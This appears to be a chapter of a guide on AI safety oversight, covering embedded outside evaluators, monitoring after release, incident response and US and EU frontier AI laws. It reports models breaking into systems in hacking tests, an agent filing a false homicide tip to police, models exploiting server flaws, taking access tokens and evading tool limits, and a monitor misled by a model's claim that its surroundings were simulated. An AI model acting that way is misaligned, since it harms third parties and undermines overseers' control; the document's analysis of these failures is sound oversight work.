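In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, so the promise covers testing, reviewing and auditing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

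That is far more access than the October reviewers had. The evaluators' independence depends on who pays them, whether they have a stake in the company, what they can publish, and what happens to them if they report an unwelcome finding.

METR's funding leaves it fairly independent. It took no payment for the November assessment and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to a METR funding update. An evaluator that got 80% of its income from one developer would find it much harder to criticise that developer. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It could probably buy at least some of them with its present funding, or publish what they would have cost.

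Anthropic's own conditions rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate. Indirect financial ties are harder to deal with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges, a fierce critic of the arrangement, points to $10 million that METR received through a RAND programme. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. For a consulting firm such as Accenture, the conditions should also cover any other business it does with the developer.

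Publication rights have varied a lot from one piece of work to the next, even within 2026:

| METR's work | Could a company block it? | What could the company change? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May | No, but it could withdraw beforehand | Could remove its own non-public information |
| Summary of the Mythos 5.1 test, September | It appeared in Anthropic's own system card | Could edit the text, which METR then had to approve |
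| Misalignment review, 20 October | Yes | Could redact anything, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | No control over the conclusions | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the best evidence |

Under the embedded scheme, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. This is a clear improvement, because a company with a veto can suppress an unfavorable review without the public knowing it existed. But a company without a veto can still control most of what the public learns, as the November assessment showed.

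Protection from retaliation is the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic invited the evaluators in and, as Gyges points out, could also send them away. It could also retaliate less openly by answering their questions more slowly. A stronger arrangement would run for a fixed term of perhaps two years, allow Anthropic to end it early only for listed reasons, and let METR publish the reason given. It would also protect Anthropic's staff, because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. The dispute over Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI could make employees elsewhere cautious about talking to evaluators.

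Amodei compared the embedded scheme to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't opt out of supervision and METR has no power to punish anyone. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. It can't delay a release or impose a fine, so its influence depends on others acting on what it publishes. But its evaluators can still be useful. Gathering transcripts for METR brought Anthropic's fourth break-in to light before the embedded scheme began.

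### Secrecy, cost, scarce expertise and capture

Giving outside reviewers access to confidential information creates another way for it to leak. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening that METR had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and has since spent more on security.

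The risk of leaks justifies controlling how evaluators work, but it is a poor reason to exclude them. METR already takes fairly strict precautions. It labels information with six levels of confidentiality, trains new staff by asking them awkward questions in mock conversations, and lets only the researchers working on an unreleased model see its output (METR, 2026). Having evaluators work on company hardware should also help, since the most sensitive files then never need to reach METR's own systems. If 1,000 employees can already read a document, giving six evaluators access increases the number of people who could leak it by 0.6%.

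A review is a modest expense for a large developer. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks comes to about half a year of one person's time. The company's staff also have to find data and answer questions, and METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for substantial effort. A small deployer needs something cheaper. Suppose the heating firm pays an outside safety engineer $3,000 to read its safety case. If there is a 20% chance that employees give advice bad enough to cost $5,000 a month, and the engineer has a 50% chance of spotting the problem, the review saves an expected $500 a month once the firm fixes it and pays for itself in six months.

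Independent reviewers with enough expertise are hard to find. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Involving more organisations should help, but new evaluators need time to gain the experience to notice a badly designed test.

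Auditors can partly make up for being few by sampling. If a developer skips a required check before 3% of its internal launches, an auditor who examines 100 launches at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Sampling works much less well for rare, serious events. Anthropic found four break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, and a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. For such events, an auditor has to examine which records the company searched, what it looked for, and whether its search finds problems that the auditor has planted.

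The last worry is capture, in which evaluators come to share the interests of the company they are supposed to check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In its account of the four-company pilot, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and its willingness to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

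Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long been concerned about AI. These ties might lead an evaluator to overstate a risk, while friends at Anthropic might lead it to understate one, and the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

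METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it has not been captured. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, and said a threshold might have been crossed when the company's public position was that it had not. But METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so neither case shows what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use. A company could reduce the risk of capture by letting someone else, such as a regulator, choose the evaluator, and by changing evaluators every few years. However, few organisations are qualified, and frequent changes would mean losing people who have only just learned how the company works, so for now it is probably better to add a second evaluator alongside the first.

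## Monitoring after release and responding to failures

Outside reviewers assess a system as it was on a particular date. METR's November review of Anthropic, for example, was nearly four months out of date when it appeared. Between reviews, the company has to watch for failures itself.

### What to measure

The heating firm could follow six measures once its assistant is in use:

| Measure | At the heating firm | How it can mislead |
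|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful output | Wrong answers per 1,000 messages, in a random sample that a person checks | The sample will probably contain no rare, severe errors |
| Misuse attempts | Messages that try to get another customer's details | A fall may mean that attackers have found wording the firm doesn't recognise |
| Safeguard coverage | Share of messages on each channel that pass through the gas filter | A small gap disappears in the average |
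| Time to detect | Days from the first bad answer until someone notices | It leaves out failures that nobody has found |
| Time to respond | Hours from noticing the problem to stopping it | It can look excellent after months of exposure |
| Near misses | Dangerous answers that the customer happened to ignore | A rise may only mean that staff have learned to report them |

Companies can easily overlook safeguard coverage because they usually report how well a filter works on the traffic it checks. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but 4% of all traffic bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the filter still blocks about 86% of them, but an attacker who discovers the bypass can send every request through it. The company should therefore list every route to the model, including routes for contractors and staff, and measure coverage on each. An easy check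 is to write a harmless test message that the filter should block, send it through every route each day, and confirm that the filter blocks it and the log records it.

Slow detection often does more damage than a slow response. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks. If it was open for three weeks, the response took up about 0.3% of that time.

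### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 9 harmful conversations and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in 1,100 flagged conversations is harmful. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

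If a reviewer needs three minutes per flag and reviews flags for six hours a day, she can get through 120 a day. The developer would need about 83 reviewers on duty every day, or 117 employees if each works five days a week. Each reviewer would see a real case about once in nine working days, and someone who is nearly always right to dismiss a flag may start dismissing them by habit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related problem in vetting the practice tasks it uses to train models. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training longer than they should have been.

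The usual remedy is a second stage, in which a slower and more thorough AI model examines everything the first detector flags. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. Staff then receive about 8 real cases and 100 false ones, which one reviewer can read in under six hours. However, the developer now finds about 8 of the 10 harmful conversations instead of 9.

That 1% may be too low, because harmless conversations that trigger the first detector probably tend to trigger the second as well. If the second stage keeps 10% of the false alarms, the developer needs eight or nine reviewers a day. The two stages can also miss the same cases. Anthropic (2026) tested its monitors on transcripts of break-ins by its models during hacking tests. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the worst case because it treated as true the model's argument that its surroundings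 were simulated. The company's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour.

The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate also depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If the system only withholds one answer, 10,000 mistakes a day may be tolerable, because they affect one conversation in 1,000. Banning 10,000 innocent customers or reporting them to the police would be unacceptable, so a person should make those decisions.

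*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. With 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms daily. The assessment therefore includes a priority score for human review, along with the kind of harm and a one-sentence explanation.

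The 78% and 94% figures come from comparing one detector with another, so they leave out harmful conversations that both missed. Such conversations are also too rare for a random sample to find, as with Anthropic's four break-ins. A developer learns more from cases that come to light in other ways, such as complaints or police inquiries. If it learns of 20 harmful conversations in these ways and the detector had flagged 14 of them, the catch rate is probably closer to 70% than to 90%. Zhang and colleagues report that their method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so those methods' counts were too low.

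### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report described several layers of protection against biological-weapons misuse, including real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, access controls and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic assumed that the filters ran wherever someone might misuse the model, and that later monitoring could catch what the filters missed.

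Neither assumption held on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The filters covered none of this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, two layers that had appeared to be separate.

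Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could stop even relatively unskilled attackers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

Because the logs were missing, no routine review could have revealed the gap. After discovering it, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

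This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, although it depends on how well one model could recognise dangerous biology. The red-teaming transcripts are weaker evidence, because a malicious red-teamer's requests would look like everyone else's. Also, by the 3/n rule, 30 clean transcripts are compatible with up to about 10% of the 378 being something worse.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. It had assessed only the routes on its list, and it later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It corrected the report's rating from "very low" to "low". The discovery also led Anthropic to think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers check for the same gaps.

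Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its commitments, but the audit for it doesn't test whether a filter is running on a particular platform. Sending a test message through each route every day would probably have exposed the gap in filtering within a day.

### A false tip to the police

The second failure came from a rule that listed what a model must not do. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making any destructive submission. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

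In a near miss on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. A safeguard on the police website marked the tip as spam and kept it from being forwarded, so the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

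The tip was one of several cases the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using web-address shorteners to evade a tool's limits. For example, Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it exploited a flaw there and ran its own commands. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

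Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine or ten days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection was slow partly because the company had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A company that reviews 5% of transcripts has a 95% chance of missing any given bad run. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents, but it took another four weeks to find the tip.

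In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some evaluations offline, stopped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It also built tools that blocked all the known cases in tests. A tool built after a failure should at least stop that failure, so a better test would use cases that the tool's builders have not seen. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification.

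The instructions could also be safer if they listed permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, instead of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden actions leaves out any that its author didn't think of. In August, Anthropic had already asked organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models to state the permitted actions in every prompt, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the earlier break-ins, the models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have encouraged them to treat real systems as simulated.

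A company should treat its first explanation of a failure as provisional. On 30 July, Anthropic described those break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. If it had closed the investigation in July, it would have fixed the network settings and done less about the models' behaviour.

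### What incident databases can count

Companies can also learn from one another's failures through public incident databases, though these are a poor guide to how often failures happen. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-generated summary and is about the publication of a risk report. A count of entries could therefore include company disclosures as well as injuries.

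Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. AISI's hacking test provided both, so Anthropic could report unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. A public database usually lacks the total number of uses, and it contains only the failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Comparing companies by their number of entries can therefore make the one with the higher failure rate look safer. Suppose one company has 12 entries from 500 million conversations and finds and discloses half of its incidents, while another has 3 entries from 20 million conversations and finds and discloses a tenth. The first had 24 incidents, or about one in 21 million conversations. The second had 30, or about one in 670,000, so its rate is about 31 times as high even though it has a quarter as many entries.

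Companies' own reports on misuse have the same limit. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show what attackers try, but a rise in the number of disrupted operations could come from more attackers or better detection.

Databases are much better for finding harm scenarios. A bank that reads about even one agent submitting a police form has reason to ask which forms its own agent could submit.

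### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

The company should decide in advance which events will send it back to an earlier step:

| Event | Example | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier updates the model behind the assistant | Product tests |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can now issue refunds | List of harms and scenarios |
| New users or route of access | Contractors get an account of their own | Coverage and error rates for that group |
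| New attack | Someone publishes wording that defeats the filter | Safeguard tests |
| Incident or near miss | The assistant tells a customer to ignore an alarm | Every estimate that assumed this was rarer |

It also needs a fixed date for reassessment, because a slow change may never set off any of these. A safety framework on METR's website (2025) has separate sections on monitoring after release, updates to each model's report, readiness for serious incidents, and triggers for reassessing the framework.

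For common failures, a company can investigate when reports reach a set number. Suppose the heating firm normally gets about 10 complaints a month about wrong answers, and the complaints are independent. If it investigates whenever it gets 16 or more in a month, it will have a false alarm about once in 20 months. If the true rate doubles, there is an 84% chance that complaints will reach 16 in the first month. With a trigger of 20, false alarms almost disappear, but the firm has only a 53% chance of noticing a doubling in the first month. The lower trigger is better here because an unnecessary investigation takes only a few hours. A single case of the carbon monoxide error should be enough to trigger an investigation.

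A trigger also has to commit the company to action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company can follow such a rule without doing anything. The trigger should specify who acts, by when, and which part of the system stays off in the meantime. The company must also meet any legal deadline for reporting the incident, even if its own investigation is unfinished.

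### Revising a standard without lowering it

A company that breaks its own safety standard should record the breach under the old wording before discussing whether that wording was right. Suppose the standard requires filters on 99.9% of exchanges, and the company discovers that they covered 96%. It might be tempted to change the wording to "99.9% of customer exchanges", which could sound more precise but would leave out contractors, and report full compliance the next day.

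Anthropic's change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such revisions. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic discloses the change in its August 2026 risk report. The old wording was vague, so two honest assessors could have applied it differently. But Anthropic also wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, though they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to declare the threshold crossed.

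thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks the bar should be much higher when a decision is pending, and that companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count. This seems right. One practical version is to apply a looser rule only to later models, and to publish the result for the current model under both wordings. A company that finds the old result embarrassing has a strong reason to publish only the new one.

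When a company discovers that a filter failed, it should normally keep the same limit on harm, because the failure doesn't make the victims any more willing to bear the risk. But it can change how it meets the limit, and sometimes a rule that looks weaker protects people better. For example, suppose the developer with 10,000 flags a day has a standard that requires a person to read every flag, but has only 20 reviewers. They read 2,400 flags a day, about a quarter of the total, and find on average 2 of the 9 real cases. If the developer drops the rule and adds the second stage, people read only about 108 flags a day but find 8 real cases. The developer can defend that revision by comparing how much harm gets through before and after it.

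Small revisions also add up. If a company loosens a limit by 10% in each of five revisions, the final limit is 61% higher than the original. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy marked up to show changes from the previous one, so individual changes are easy to find. But versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect within ten weeks of one another, and a reader who checks only the latest comparison can miss the cumulative change. Companies should therefore also publish each new version with a comparison to the first and list the failures that led to each change.

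## Meeting laws and industry-wide standards

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a developer could apparently loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and justification.

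The EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) also attach legal duties to such frameworks.

### Who must do what, and by when

The three state laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the current RAISE Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an earlier text of the Illinois bill, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the version the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

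All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once training exceeds 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet the Act's duties for such models.

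| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Written framework | Risk tiers, safeguards and rules for accepting risk; goes to the EU's AI Office | Public; ten topics | Public; the same topics "in detail" | Public; the same topics |
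| At release | Model report to the AI Office | Public report that summarises the risk assessments | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
| Risk from internal use | Part of the assessment, which begins with training | Summary to the state every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | The state must agree to any other schedule | As in New York |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
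| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

In all three states, a developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

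Suppose a developer learns at noon on a Monday that someone has stolen its model and used it in an attack that injured people. If more people are in danger, it has until noon on Tuesday to alert the police. It has until Thursday to tell New York and Illinois, until Saturday to tell the EU's AI Office, and until Tuesday of the third week to tell California. In practice, it should write one report by Thursday and send it to all four regulators.

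New York's 72-hour deadline starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. But none of these deadlines starts before the developer notices a possible incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the police, and those days wouldn't have counted under rules like these.

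The state laws don't apply to the heating firm because it doesn't train a frontier model, but consumer and gas safety laws still do. The firm can use the developer's public report, which must list the model's intended uses, any general restrictions and the languages it supports. If Spanish isn't listed, that likely explains the firm's high error rate with Spanish-speaking customers.

### Small fines and uncovered companies

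A developer with $20 billion a year in revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% is $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. (The revenue figure is invented.)

A fine deters a company that looks only at money if the fine times the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. If skipping a test saves $5 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine must exceed $50 million. The states' fines are far below that. They may still matter, because a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and help people suing it. It is also unclear whether a court would count an eleven-month lapse as one violation or many.

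Smaller developers face even weaker rules. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the 10^26 limit must publish a basic report on the model and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to write a framework, and the main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers. So a well-funded newcomer with little revenue could train a very capable model and conceal an accident without facing those penalties.

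The computing limit will also cover less over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The EU's law would still cover both newer models, but the state laws would not. California's legislature recognised this and wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might need further legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

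### Whose standard the law enforces

A law can require a company to follow its own framework, specify what the framework must contain, or set the safe level of risk directly. The state laws require companies to follow their frameworks and specify a little of the content. A framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal use, but the company chooses the approach.

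A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks can punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer's framework forbids release unless its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. It measures 98%, releases anyway and breaks the law. A second developer promises to apply filters "as appropriate", blocks 60% and complies, although it lets through 20 times as many dangerous requests. The first developer's lawyers would probably suggest adopting the second's wording.

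The laws contain two partial remedies. All three forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, so the second developer can't advertise its filters as nearly perfect. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and lets a new state office write rules and ask for more reporting. That office could perhaps reject "as appropriate" as too vague, but the Act doesn't define how much risk is too much.

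The EU goes further than California in specifying what a company's safety framework must contain. Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must define tiers for each risk, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can disagree, demand further measures and restrict the model's sale in the EU. California's attorney general, by contrast, mainly has to show that a company broke its own rules, missed a required filing or misled the public.

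None of the four laws sets a maximum risk. The state laws' definition of "catastrophic risk" covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Like xAI's definition of catastrophic misuse, it sets no limit on likelihood. SB 53 would not forbid a developer from accepting a 1% yearly chance of such an event.

New York's original RAISE bill went further. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have banned the release of a model if its developer determined that it created an "unreasonable" risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*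 (2026). An amended version became law on 27 March 2026 and brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Hochul had a point. A ban on unreasonable risk covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a court would call a 1 in 10,000 chance unreasonable. The ban also depended on what the developer determined, which would have given developers a reason not to examine risks too closely. A numerical limit would be clearer, but nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to enforce one strictly. A modest improvement would be to add an eleventh topic to the list, requiring each company to state the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. The state wouldn't have to choose the number, and the public could compare the companies.

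### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

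Most of the failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify. The false tip injured nobody, and the missing biological-weapons filters led to no known harm. The first category also doesn't cover a model that a thief has copied but not yet used, although an early warning would be most useful then.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California will still need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports it gets. One solution is to require reports for only a narrow category of incidents and add a protected channel for reporting near misses, as Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes. Companies would have less reason to hide a near miss if reporting it couldn't lead to a fine.

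Employees can fill some of the gap. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's Act has none, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

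SB 53's protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not outside evaluators such as METR. That omission matters after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. Whatever happened in that case, an employee who wants the law's protection should go to the attorney general first. Legislators could also add evaluators that a company has formally brought in.

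### Can anyone check compliance?

Carnegie's report describes the logic of SB 53 as "trust but verify". AI changes so fast that detailed rules might be wrong by the time they took effect, but waiting to regulate could expose people to serious danger. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and uses that evidence to write better rules later.

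Critics think California has so far trusted companies more than it has checked them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". This criticism seems right, based on the text of the law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but the companies write them, and the law requires no audit. Carnegie's report also says that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation.

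The report is mainly a guide to carrying out SB 53, so it can't show whether the law has reduced any risk. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since joined organisations that the law directly involves. One now works at the office that receives reports under it, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. California's first official summary of incidents is not due before January 2027, and it will be anonymised.

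Illinois is the first state to require audits. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that those processes work. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

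An audit like this might well have found Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms if the framework had promised filters everywhere. It would do much less about a weak framework, because the developer that promised filters "as appropriate" and blocked 60% of dangerous requests could get a clean audit every year.

The duties to have a framework and to audit it don't start until January 2028. If AI agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 12 times as long by then as in December 2026.

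### One document for the law and another for promises

Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is not written to meet every legal duty, and it publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Companies have good reasons to keep the two separate. An ambitious promise becomes a liability when the law enforces it, so a company that could publish only one document would probably remove its boldest goals. A voluntary policy can also include research plans and recommendations for the whole industry, which would make no sense as legal duties. The law may also require a company to address topics that the policy leaves out, as the EU's Code does with manipulation.

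The public may read a company's voluntary policy when only its compliance framework is legally enforceable. Suppose the policy promises filters on 99.9% of exchanges, the framework promises "appropriate filters", and the filters actually cover 96%. The company has broken its policy but probably not its framework. It could also loosen the policy without publishing a justification, which SB 53 would require if it loosened the framework.

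The ban on misleading statements limits this, since it covers anything a frontier developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk. A company that keeps advertising the 99.9% after learning of the 96% would be taking a legal risk. But a promise made sincerely isn't a false statement, even if the company later breaks it.

A company with one document that the law enforces and another that is voluntary should say on the first page of each which is which, and list every place where the voluntary one is stricter. Employees need to know which one to follow when the two differ. The simplest rule is to follow the stricter one and have a named executive approve any exception.

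### How one framework can serve several laws

A company can also write a single framework that satisfies several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how. It is a template, free for anyone to copy, and it marks which clauses come from the EU's Act and Code, which come from SB 53, and which are METR's own additions. Much of the work overlaps:

| Part of the framework | What the EU's Code adds | What SB 53 adds |
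|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tiers for each of four set risks | Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
| Timing | Assessment from the start of training | A review before release or extensive internal use |
| Outside evaluators | Access to the most capable versions, with few safeguards on | A description of how the company uses third parties |
| Internal use | Part of the general assessment | Regular summaries to the state |
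| Updates | Assessment every year and after material changes | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days |

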